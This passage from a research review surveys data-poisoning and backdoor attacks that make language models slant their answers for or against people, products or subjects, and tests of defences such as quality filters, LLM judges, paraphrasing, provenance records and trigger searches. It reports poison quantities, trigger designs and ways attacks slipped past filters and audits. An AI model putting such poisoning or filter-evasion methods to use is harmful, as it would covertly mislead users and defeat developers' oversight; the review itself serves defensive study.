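*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoored recommendations in newer models, using an AI agent to choose the triggers, write the poisoned examples and discard the unconvincing ones. In one scenario, the attack was meant to make a model recommend McDonald's whenever someone mentioned fast food. With ten poisoned examples, it succeeded in 61% of tests on Llama 3.1, 46% on Mistral and 31% on Qwen 2.5, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. With 200, it succeeded in 94% to 96% of tests. A model without a backdoor presumably also names McDonald's fairly often when asked about fast food, so part of the success with ten examples may not be due to the poison.

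The 200 examples made up 20% of a small training set, so this result does not improve on VPI's 0.1%. The agent's poison was also no more effective overall than the hand-designed alternatives that Li and colleagues tested, including a version of VPI. But the agent saves labour, and its triggers scored higher for stealth. In another scenario, which concerns sentiment more directly, phrases resembling "as an expert reviewer" make the model write systematically favourable or unfavourable reviews of scientific papers.

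### Preference data

An attacker can also poison the data used in preference training, which consists of pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts the response people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

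*Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies attacks on RLHF that poison two public preference datasets. One contains 349,000 training pairs derived from votes in an online community. The other, HH-RLHF, contains user requests, each with two candidate replies and a label for the preferred one. The attacker adds 2,000 pairs to HH-RLHF, or 4.6% of the total. Some of these pairs match a poisoned reply with a rejected reply from the original data. Others match it with a text that expresses the opposite sentiment about the same subject. The second kind is presumably necessary because a reward model trained only on the first could learn to reward any mention of the subject, whether friendly or hostile.

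Developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred replies before they train the reward model. In the *Best-of-Venom* set-up, the poison therefore also makes up 2.3% of the fine-tuning data, and the same poisoned data biases both stages of training. Its share of the preference data is 46 times the share that sufficed for VPI, although preference poisoning may work with less.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 widely used models in eight scenarios of preference poisoning. It found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned pairs and the effect, which suggests that the effect changes gradually rather than starting at a threshold. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and the influence of size differed between model families. The effect also spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. This might be a drawback for an attacker who wants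 to slant answers about one subject, since every additional subject gives someone another chance to notice. These results apply to preference poisoning in general and do not isolate sentiment.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) is a closer match to the attacks on Biden and OpenAI. The trigger is the subject of AI, and the backdoored model expresses a negative view of AI without being asked for an opinion. The paper's preference experiment adapts the training procedure of *PoisonBench* to two models and poisons 10% of the pairs. The poisoned training made both models slant their answers to new requests more often. Both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark for the HH data, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have seen progress.

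The attack nevertheless succeeded less often than it did through ordinary fine-tuning. To find out why, the researchers calculated a margin for each request x:

m(x) = log P(chosen response | x) − log P(rejected response | x)

A positive margin means that the model gives the slanted response a higher probability than its alternative. The models learned this preference, but it carried over only partly to the answers they generated. Preference training compares two existing texts. In a hypothetical case, the model might initially give the slanted text a probability of one in a billion and the neutral text two in a billion. Training could reverse these figures, producing a positive margin, but the model would still almost always write some third answer. Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains the model to produce the slanted answer directly.

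One likely advantage of preference data for an outside contributor is that developers usually train on it last, so less clean training follows that could weaken the slant.

### Pre-training data

Pre-training is the easiest stage for an outsider to reach, because developers collect the text from the public web and cannot read it all. But a slant planted there has to survive instruction tuning and preference training to reach the finished chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with fine-tuning and preference training (DPO) on clean data.

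Their "belief manipulation" attack, the one relevant to sentiment, used 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 pairs of things that can be compared factually, such as the lengths of two rivers. In the poisoned conversations, a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the attacker's choice, which for the factual pairs was always the wrong answer. The researchers do not call the attack a backdoor, because it requires no special string and affects anyone who asks. By the definitions used here, the request for a comparison acts as a semantic trigger.

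After both later stages of training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for products as well as facts. In one example, the largest model claimed that Texas is slightly smaller than California and supported this with invented areas for both states. The test used new wordings of the questions, so the models had not merely memorised the poisoned conversations.

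The result is less direct evidence about sentiment. The researchers compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, one saying that HP makes the better printer and the other that Epson does. This measures which company the model ranks higher, but an open-ended answer about HP might be no more positive than before. The ranking would be enough for a company that wanted recommendations, but a politician who wanted flattering biographies would need the model's open-ended writing to change too.

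The 0.1% also covered all 100 comparisons. If the researchers divided it evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. That small share still amounts to thousands of short conversations about each comparison, far more than the 52 examples that slanted Alpaca.

Zhang and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison 0.1% of a model's pre-training data. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could get edits to at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia into the copies that developers download. Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the pre-training data for OLMo, the open model their experiments were based on, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

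Two of the three other attacks survived the later training. When a trigger string appeared, one made the model write gibberish and the other made it repeat its prompt. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after the later training the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones. One possible reason is that safety training contains many refusals, which contradict this behaviour, whereas hardly anything in ordinary fine-tuning data contradicts a preference for HP. If so, product preferences and sentiment towards minor subjects should persist fairly well, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full OLMo, so their models were weaker than finished ones of the same size.

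Developers also update existing models by continuing to pre-train them on new text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines poisoning at this stage, tracing how a model's internal representation of a fact changes as the new text repeats plausible false statements. It studies factual knowledge, not sentiment.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples determines how the risk changes as models grow. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to supply more poisoned data. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker's work stays the same and there are more places to hide the examples.

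Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on clean text in proportion to their size, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger string. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

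In two further experiments, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One trigger switched a model's output from English to German, and the other made Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues did not test sentiment in these experiments, and there is good reason to doubt that their result applies to a well-known subject. Their triggers were tokens chosen for the attack, which hardly ever appear in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to weaken the association. But Joe Biden appears in a great deal of ordinary text, and a larger training set contains more of it, which could weaken a sentiment planted by the attack.

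The fine-tuning experiment leaves this possibility open. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and they increased only the unrelated, harmless data. The results therefore show that adding a lot of unrelated data barely weakens a backdoor, but they don't show what happens when the amount of related clean data grows too.

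Yan and colleagues varied the amount of clean material about the poisoned subject. They kept 260 poisoned examples about Biden in Alpaca's 52,000 and added clean examples about him. With no additions, 44.5% of the answers were negative. The figure fell to 29% with 130 clean examples, 21.5% with 260 and 13% with 520. The effect shrank by more than two thirds while the number and overall share of poisoned examples stayed the same. At least in this experiment, the balance between poisoned and clean examples about the same subject mattered more than the number or overall share of poisoned examples.

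The 52 poisoned examples were only 0.1% of the training data, but they made up almost 90% of the examples about Biden, because Alpaca's original data contained only seven requests that mentioned him.

An attacker would therefore probably need more poison to slant a model against a famous politician than against a newcomer, and more still as text about the politician accumulates. A new product or an unknown candidate is closer to a token trigger, because little clean text exists to dilute the poison, so a small, nearly constant number of poisoned examples may well be enough. Yan and colleagues tested dilution on only one politician and one small model, and only during instruction tuning, so extending their result to pre-training is a guess.

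Most other experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because they vary the poison in a dataset of fixed size, where the two rise together. Fu and colleagues did this in effect by varying the share, and Yan and colleagues did it by using 26 to 1,040 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data, and whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages of training. In their language experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

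### Language, emotion and voice as triggers

Since VPI, researchers have found that a trigger can also be a feature of the user rather than of the subject. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the language of the request as the trigger. A user who writes in German, for example, gets the attacker's response, while users of other languages get normal answers. With 5% poisoned data, the basic attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time on the task used for training, but its average success rate across six tasks was only 38%. Training the model on examples designed to make the trigger work on other tasks raised that average by up to 37 percentage points.

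In one version of the attack, the model produced a fixed sentence calling speakers of the language less intelligent, an insult that anyone who received it would notice at once. In another, it always chose option A. Neither version was sentiment steering in the sense of slanting an otherwise useful answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotion as the trigger in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*. They rewrote ordinary requests in an emotional style, for example as angry demands, without changing the task. With 364 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, the attack succeeded in more than 99% of tests on four models with about 7 billion weights. Capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji on neutral requests activated the backdoor only 45% of the time, even when combined. Emotional requests without those features still activated it 93% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers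 rewrote the requests to remove the emotion, so the models had learned to respond to something broader than those features.

In this attack, the emotion is in the user's request, and the output is a fixed response or a wrong label, with no slant for or against a subject. Liu and colleagues also include an attack called VPI in their comparison, but their version inserts the literal words "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of a request and trains the model to give a fixed response. Its success rate of over 98% can't be compared with the result from Yan and colleagues, who got negative answers about OpenAI 72% of the time, because Liu and colleagues' version uses a token trigger and trains a much simpler behaviour.

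In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made a particular person's voice the trigger in models that process speech. Their attacker controls the fine-tuning and needs recordings of the target, but no access to what the target says later. With two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench, supplemented by cloned speech, the backdoor activated on 90% of her other recordings in one speech-recognition model and 97% in another. The false activation rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%, respectively.

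In these tests the model transcribed whatever Dench said as "I am hacked". Another version of the attack reverses sentences by adding or removing a negation, so that "didn't" becomes "did". Of the newer attacks, this comes closest to controlling sentiment, since it could turn a speaker's praise into criticism. But it reverses what the person says on any subject, and it falsifies their words instead of slanting an answer the model composes.

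## Can inspecting the training data catch it?

A developer who finds poisoned examples in the dataset before training can remove them without paying for a second training run. But a critical answer to a question about Joe Biden's health care plan is normal in a dataset, so one such example doesn't prove an attack.

### What a filter can look for

Token triggers are the easiest target, because a string that ordinary people don't write will be far more common in the poisoned data than elsewhere. A word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset D with a reference dataset R that the developer trusts. For each word w it calculates

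ratio(w) = f(w, D) / (f(w, R) + ε)

where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an invented trigger makes up 200 of every million words in D and never occurs in R. If ε is one in a million, the ratio is 200, while an ordinary word such as "table" scores about 1. The filter removes every example that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold.

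A semantic trigger can also raise a ratio, since it is often a name. Alpaca's original data hardly mentioned Biden, so even the smallest successful attacks on him, with a few dozen poisoned examples, made his name several times more common. However, adding some honest questions about American politics would set off the same alarm, so somebody would still have to read the answers and decide whether they were fair.

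Another approach is to grade each answer for quality. The developer doesn't have to guess which subject is slanted, but the method relies on slanted answers being slightly worse. A language model can also rate how friendly or hostile each answer is towards its subject. Honest writing also contains praise and criticism, so a single rating reveals little, but an average over all the answers about one subject might show a skew. The developer would have to choose which subjects to average over, and a large dataset mentions many.

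Finally, software can convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Poisoned examples with a common subject or style may then form a tight group or lie far from the other examples. These methods usually assume that poisoned examples are a minority and differ from the rest of the data.

### Filtering by quality

Yan and colleagues tested a quality filter against virtual prompt injection. Their poisoned data omits the instruction that produced each slanted answer, so the answer should fit the visible request slightly less well. They had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 training examples and kept only those above a threshold. They took the grading prompt and threshold from AlpaGasus, a project by Chen and colleagues to train a better Alpaca on less data.

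Filtering reduced three of the six slants, the one against Biden and both about OpenAI, to about the level of a clean model. It weakened the other three but didn't eliminate them. The table shows how many of the 520 poisoned examples remained after filtering, calculated from the dataset sizes and poisoned shares that Yan and colleagues report. The last column gives GPT-4's average grade, out of 10, for answers on each subject from the backdoored model trained without filtering.

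| Planted slant | Poisoned examples left | Poisoned share after filtering | Grade of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | about 3 | 0.03% | 4.4 |
| Against Biden | about 14 | 0.15% | 5.3 |
| For OpenAI | about 12 | 0.13% | 6.0 |
| Against abortion | about 64 | 0.70% | 6.4 |
| For abortion | about 83 | 0.90% | 6.7 |
| For Biden | about 106 | 1.14% | 6.6 |

The filter removed many poisoned examples in every case, but it also removed 82% of the whole dataset, leaving between 9,139 and 9,260 examples. Removing 82% at random would have left about 93 of the 520 poisoned examples. The filter did barely better than that on the favourable answers about abortion. It kept favourable answers about Biden slightly more often than clean data, so the poisoned share of that dataset rose from 1% to 1.14%.

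The filter's success seems to depend on how much the slant lowers the quality of the model's answers. It caught nearly all the poison where the answers became clearly worse, but little more than chance would where they stayed good. Praise of Biden, for example, can be a good answer to a question about him. An attacker could exploit this by keeping only poisoned answers that a grader rates highly, and the agent in *AutoBackdoor* already discards unconvincing ones.

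Losing four fifths of the Alpaca data may have done little harm, because the dataset contains many poor answers, and Yan and colleagues cite work showing that a small set of good examples can be enough for instruction tuning. Pre-training needs enormous amounts of text, and having a chatbot grade all of it would be very costly.

Instead of filtering, a developer could have a trusted model write new answers to all the requests, which should remove any slant that exists only in the answers. Yan and colleagues mention this defence but did not test it, since changing the source of the answers could greatly change the quality of the data. The developer would also lose whatever they wanted from the original answers. Yan and colleagues also suggest adding clean examples about the subject. This weakened the slant against Biden, but they doubt that anyone could cover every controversial subject this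 way.

### Preferences from unrelated text

A filter that looks for praise, hostility or a suspicious name can work only if the poisoned examples relate to the subject of the chosen sentiment. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a preference from text that never mentions the thing preferred, an effect they called subliminal learning. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that their study first appeared as a preprint and that *Nature* published it in 2026.

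*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case. One model, the teacher, is told to be obsessed with cats and to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A different model, the student, then trains on the numbers. A person reading the training data would find only numbers, yet the student sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

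Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. It almost disappeared when they trained Qwen on text from GPT-4o. One hypothesis is that a model's weights link certain numbers to certain animals by accident, and that the teacher and the student share these links only if they started from the same weights. If so, an attacker would need to know which model the victim was going to train. Number sequences are also unusual in an instruction dataset, so subliminal learning in its original form was not much of a practical threat.

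### A test of eleven defences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a similar effect from data that a developer might actually use. Their poisoned datasets pair ordinary requests from Alpaca with very short answers. In the dataset meant to make a model's outputs favor the United Kingdom, the answer to a request to explain what an API is reads "A software intermediary." A developer would think the data was meant to teach a model to answer briefly. Training on it does have that effect, shortening GPT-4.1's answers to a standard set of questions from an average of 273 characters to about 33.

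The preference also passed between unrelated models. Text written by Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a shared starting point can't explain this transfer. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text learn similar associations between subjects and subtle habits of wording, but they have not identified the features responsible.

The main experiments used four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four student models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 13 billion). To measure success, the researchers gave each model 50 variations of a request to name its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. They counted how often the answer named the subject, and how often it named either the subject or something closely related, such as Christianity or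 Eastern Orthodoxy for Catholicism.

Two of the eleven defences filtered examples by word frequency, and two used GPT-5.1 mini as a judge. Each pair had a basic version, in which the defender did not know what the attack was, and an "oracle" version. The oracle word filter had a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference, and the oracle judge received a full description of the attack, including its subject. No real defender would have either. Another defence had GPT-5.1 mini paraphrase every answer. Four more used embeddings to look for unusual examples, and one trained a classifier on labelled samples of the poison. The eleventh, a control, removed 10% of the examples at random.

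The researchers first checked that the filters could catch other attacks. The basic word filter and the basic judge each found 100% of the poisoned examples in a dataset with a planted trigger word, "BadMagick". When given a description of the attack, the judge also caught every poisoned example in two less obvious datasets, one of which trains a model to adopt a Hitler persona. In another check, the name of a flower secretly encoded the answer to a multiple-choice question. GPT-5, which was given the code, removed all 1,035 encoded examples and none of the 1,035 clean ones.

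None of the four filters flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples. The table gives the share of poisoned examples each filter flagged.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word filter, oracle | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

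Even these low figures overstate how well the basic filters worked. The researchers set the word filter's threshold to flag about 5% of a harmless dataset, and it flagged about the same share of the poisoned datasets, often because of code formatting. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a much higher share than it flagged in any poisoned dataset.

The oracle judge did find some real traces. From the pro-UK data it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, and another with the British spelling "optimisation". From the pro-Stalin data it removed the suggested password "Vostok77". But these examples were rare, and removing them made little difference to the trained models.

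### What remained after filtering

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject or a near neighbour as its favourite.

| Subject | Clean data | Poisoned, no defence | After the oracle judge | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 2% | 84% | 92% | 74% |
| Reagan | 0% | 84% | 80% | 44% |
| Stalin | 0% | 47% | 39% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 52% | 64% | 52% |

With only 50 questions per test, the results are noisy, so the rise from 84% to 92% for Catholicism doesn't show that filtering strengthened the attack. After paraphrasing, for instance, GPT-4.1 named Reagan himself in 60% of answers on the narrower count but only 44% on the broader one, which should include everything in the narrower. The two counts presumably come from separate sets of answers, so a single 16-point gap could be chance.

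The averages across all four student models and all four subjects are more reliable. The models named the exact subject in 56% of answers after random removal, 48% after the oracle judge and 36% after paraphrasing, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean data. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is a fair description of the judge's effect, but paraphrasing removed about a third of the preference, which is substantial even though a strong preference remained.

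Paraphrasing may have done no better because it keeps an answer's content. The paraphrase of "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." changed the British term "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept the same items. If the choice of items partly conveys the preference, rewording the answer will not remove it. The researchers did not test the stronger step of having a trusted model write a new answer to each request.

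The defences based on embeddings also failed. After they filtered the data, GPT-4.1 mini still named the exact subject in 30% to 82% of answers. However, the datasets were entirely poisoned, so a method that looks for an unusual minority had no clean majority to use for comparison. The result is therefore weak evidence of how such methods would perform on a mixed dataset.

The classifier trained on the poison sorted single examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Discarding every example it did not label clean reduced the pro-Stalin preference in GPT-4.1 mini from 65% to zero, but the other three preferences survived, at 34% to 56%.

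A classifier that is wrong about most single examples could still be useful for judging a whole dataset. If it labels a much larger share of a new dataset "pro-UK" than it does of clean data, the difference over thousands of examples is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could then reject the dataset without knowing which examples were poisoned. This would require samples of poisoned data for the right subject, which a real defender is unlikely to have. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing whole datasets but did not test this method.

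### Questioning the trained models

The researchers also audited the finished models, which doesn't require the training data. They asked the pro-Reagan models questions such as where their loyalty lay and "What's your favorite thing?", then had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged 100% of cases for all four models, compared with 30% for a clean Gemma 3.

A developer would often have learned from GPT-5 that something was wrong, but not what it was. GPT-5 identified the problem as steered sentiment in 60% of cases for Gemma 3, 30% for GPT-4.1 mini, 10% for GPT-4.1 and none for OLMo 2. It mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of cases for any model. The only clean model in the comparison was a Gemma 3, so it is also unclear how often GPT-5 would have flagged a clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo 2.

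Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another and a third grades the conversation, did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one. On its ten-point scale for whether a model needs attention, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean model scored 6.4.

Unlike the unconditional preferences described so far, Draganov and colleagues also built a true backdoor, which made a model favour Catholicism when Reagan came up. Half of its training data was clean. All four models named Catholicism more often after a mention of Reagan than after unrelated words such as "jazz", and the backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. Mentioning the United States also had some effect, so the targeting was imperfect. The reverse backdoor, meant to make a model favour Reagan when Catholicism came up, worked much worse.

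Direct questions were far less useful against this backdoor. GPT-5 found something unusual in 80% of cases for Gemma 3, but in only 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 mini and none for OLMo 2. The rate for the clean model was 10%. GPT-5 never identified a backdoor from these answers or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. This is unsurprising, because the questions did not contain the trigger.

### How far the result reaches

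Phantom Transfer shows that a filter can miss nearly all of an attack even when it has a complete description of it. It does not show that an outsider could use the method by slipping in a few examples. The main experiments used only poisoned training data, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for token triggers. A realistic attacker using this method would supply most or all of a fine-tuning dataset. A paid annotator who contributes 0.1% of the dataset would probably fail, although the same share was enough for virtual prompt injection.

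The measure of success is also narrow. Draganov and colleagues did not test ordinary answers for slant, and a model that names Reagan as its favourite president when pressed might still write a balanced account of his tax policy. There is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's stated favourite. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader in 36% of tests after clean training, but never after pro-Stalin training. Still, when a chatbot names Catholicism as its favourite religion, users have an obvious reason for suspicion that readers of a subtly slanted summary lack.

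The method's effect also varied unpredictably between subjects. The researchers tried it with 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma 3. With the largest model, which has 27 billion weights, only 11 of the 30 were named more often by at least ten percentage points. Nelson Mandela gained 48 points, Barack Obama 8, Winston Churchill 2 and Angela Merkel none. Nobody could have reached 100%, because half of the questions asked for people such as the greatest mathematician or explorer. Even so, an attacker working for a politician would have little reason to rely on the method.

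Poisoned training also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which a developer might notice. When Gemma 3 wrote the training answers, GPT-4.1 scored 70% after clean training and 50% to 64% after poisoned training. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 56% to between 23% and 36%. All the tests of filters used these Gemma-written datasets. When GPT-4.1 wrote the poisoned answers instead, its score hardly fell, but its pro-Stalin data did not produce a preference for Stalin.

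The researchers thought the poisoned examples seemed harmless, but did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything. A person reading hundreds of answers might notice a preference for tea. The researchers also trained all their open models with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA in its title. If Phantom Transfer also depends on LoRA, training all of a model's weights might be a defence. The GPT-4.1 results can't settle this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

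### Records of where data came from

The origin of a training example might reveal poisoning that its text does not. A provenance record lists who supplied each example, which person or model wrote it, and any later changes. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these records with audits of datasets and finished models, but they did not test them, so the case for provenance rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

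The most practical benefit is probably a limit on how much any one supplier can contribute. An attack that depends on its share of the data becomes weaker when the developer mixes in other material, provided they have enough from sources they trust. A limit would do less against virtual prompt injection, which needed only a few dozen examples. But if an audit suggested a slant against Biden, the developer could use records to trace the relevant examples to a supplier, remove everything from that supplier and train again.

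Data can be poisoned even when the record of its source is accurate. The model text-davinci-003 wrote both Alpaca's original answers and the slanted ones that Yan and colleagues added, so a record that named only the model would have been identical for both. The record would also have to include the instructions the model received, and a dishonest supplier could leave those out. Text from the web is even harder to check, because an edit made to Wikipedia shortly before someone copies the site would carry the name of a source that most developers trust.

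Records also do nothing when the builder of the model is the attacker, unless someone outside the company can check them.

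## Can a finished model be tested for a hidden slant?

People who use a finished model can rarely inspect its training data. They may have its weights, or only its answers to their requests, to judge whether it is slanted for or against someone. Researchers have built many backdoor detectors for this situation, but most search for a wrong label or a fixed output rather than a slanted answer.

### Why most detectors don't carry over

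Researchers designed many early detectors for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A common technique, trigger inversion, takes each label in turn and searches for an addition that makes the classifier give that label to almost any input. If the search succeeds, the addition is probably the attacker's trigger or something close to it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out in *Spinning Language Models* that such defences assume every input has one correct label, which the trigger changes. A news story has no single correct summary, and the defender may not know which slant the attacker wanted, so they can't tell whether a particular summary is a sign of a backdoor.

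Even with a classifier, the search can turn up words that nobody planted. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a clean model towards the label "positive" because it is a word of praise. The defender has to exclude such words beforehand. A search for anything that makes a chatbot sound favourable would presumably turn up many more.

Detectors built for text generators mostly rely on the attacker wanting one particular output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoored model produces the attacker's text with abnormally high and consistent confidence, which they call "sequence lock". A model with a backdoor that makes it negative about Joe Biden has no such fixed text to detect, because its answers about his health care plan and his gun policy are similar in tone but have few sentences in common.

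### The candidate-name test

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed a test that doesn't need a correct answer. It measures whether one name changes a model's outputs much more than other names do. The tester only has to send inputs and read outputs, so the test would also work on the summarisation and translation bots that other people run on social media. It has five steps:

1. Choose a list of candidate names and a set of test texts.
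2. Run the model on each text, and again on a copy with a candidate name inserted.
3. Convert both outputs into embeddings and measure the distance between them.
4. Average the distances for each candidate over all the texts, which gives that candidate's x.
5. Flag the candidate, and with it the model, if

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

M is the median of the candidates' averages. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those averages from M. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

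Suppose five names have average distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.30. The median is 0.12, and the averages differ from it by 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.18. The median of those differences is 0.01. The last name scores 0.18 / (1.4826 × 0.01), or about 12, while the name with the next highest average, 0.13, scores about 0.7. If the test used the mean and standard deviation instead, the last name would score less than 2 and go undetected, because a single extreme value raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

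Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaluated the test on three summarisers with different slants, all triggered by "Twitter", using the names of 40 large American companies as candidate triggers. The test correctly identified the spun models and the trigger. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the model represents the two names similarly. This overlap might help a tester whose list includes a rival of the target but not the target itself.

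Three models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the threshold looks low for a list this long. If the averages for a clean model followed a normal distribution, each name would have about a 1.25% chance of exceeding 2.24. With 40 independent names, a clean model would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A tester could raise the threshold, but would then miss weaker slants.

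The test also measures the size of a change but not its direction. A name that shifts a summary to a different subject also registers as a change, and even a clean model's output may change more for a controversial politician than for an accountancy firm. Comparing companies only with other companies reduces this problem. Results from a list that mixed companies and politicians would probably be harder to interpret.

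The main limitation, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge, is that the tester has to supply the names. Each name requires a run over all the test texts, so testing 40 names on XSum's roughly 11,300 test articles would mean generating about 450,000 summaries. They consider names the right place to look, because an attacker who could edit the inputs wouldn't need a backdoor to slant the outputs. But one attraction of model spinning is that it works for unknown candidates and unreleased products, whose names a tester is least likely to include.

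An attacker who knows about the test could train the model to keep its outputs similar with and without the trigger. One of the four losses in model spinning already does this, and giving it more weight weakens the slant. At the most cautious setting Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, the slant disappeared: 40.8% of summaries were positive with the trigger and 40.9% without it. They inferred this trade-off from their experiments on balancing the losses. They did not report running the test on models trained to evade it, so it is unclear whether a moderate slant of about ten percentage points would go undetected.

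### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a much larger scale, using a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models built from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Two of the four attack objectives concern sentiment. In "sentiment steering", a trigger such as "pls" makes the model answer any request in an extremely negative tone. In "entity steering", the model becomes negative whenever Elon Musk is the subject. In one example, it answers a question about Tesla's factories by attacking Musk's management. The other two objectives make a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe.

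The table shows how often outputs had the planted sentiment, using the strongest backdoor for each model.

| Model | Sentiment steering, without → with trigger | Entity steering, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2% → 83% | 0% → 95% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1% → 85% | 0% → 63% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2% → 5% | 3% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1% → 71% | 0% → 97% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 3% → 75% | 0% → 55% |
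| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1% → 8% | 0% → 100% |

The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which kind of behaviour to worry about. They don't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and don't know whether a trigger exists or what it is.

The most successful method was a simple search through a list of candidate triggers. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by the share of outputs that showed the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that build a trigger step by step, using the model's gradients, never found the planted trigger, though they did find other strings that made the models misbehave.

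Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works. That is too optimistic, because they put the trigger among the candidates themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A defender could find "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but a trigger of several words would be much harder to find this way.

The rate of false alarms varied widely. When the researchers looked for a trigger that made Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, a typical random word made it comply 53% of the time. In the Qwen3 model backdoored to mislabel harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3 model, the trigger ranked 345th. None of these cases involves sentiment. The sentiment backdoors may cause fewer false alarms, since those models almost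 never gave strongly negative answers without the trigger.

To separate planted triggers from other words that happen to work, the researchers examined the weights. They let B stand for how strongly the model's activations represent the behaviour in question, such as refusal. They then calculated σ₁, which measures how strongly a change in the input can alter B's sensitivity to the weights. For a candidate c, the ratio

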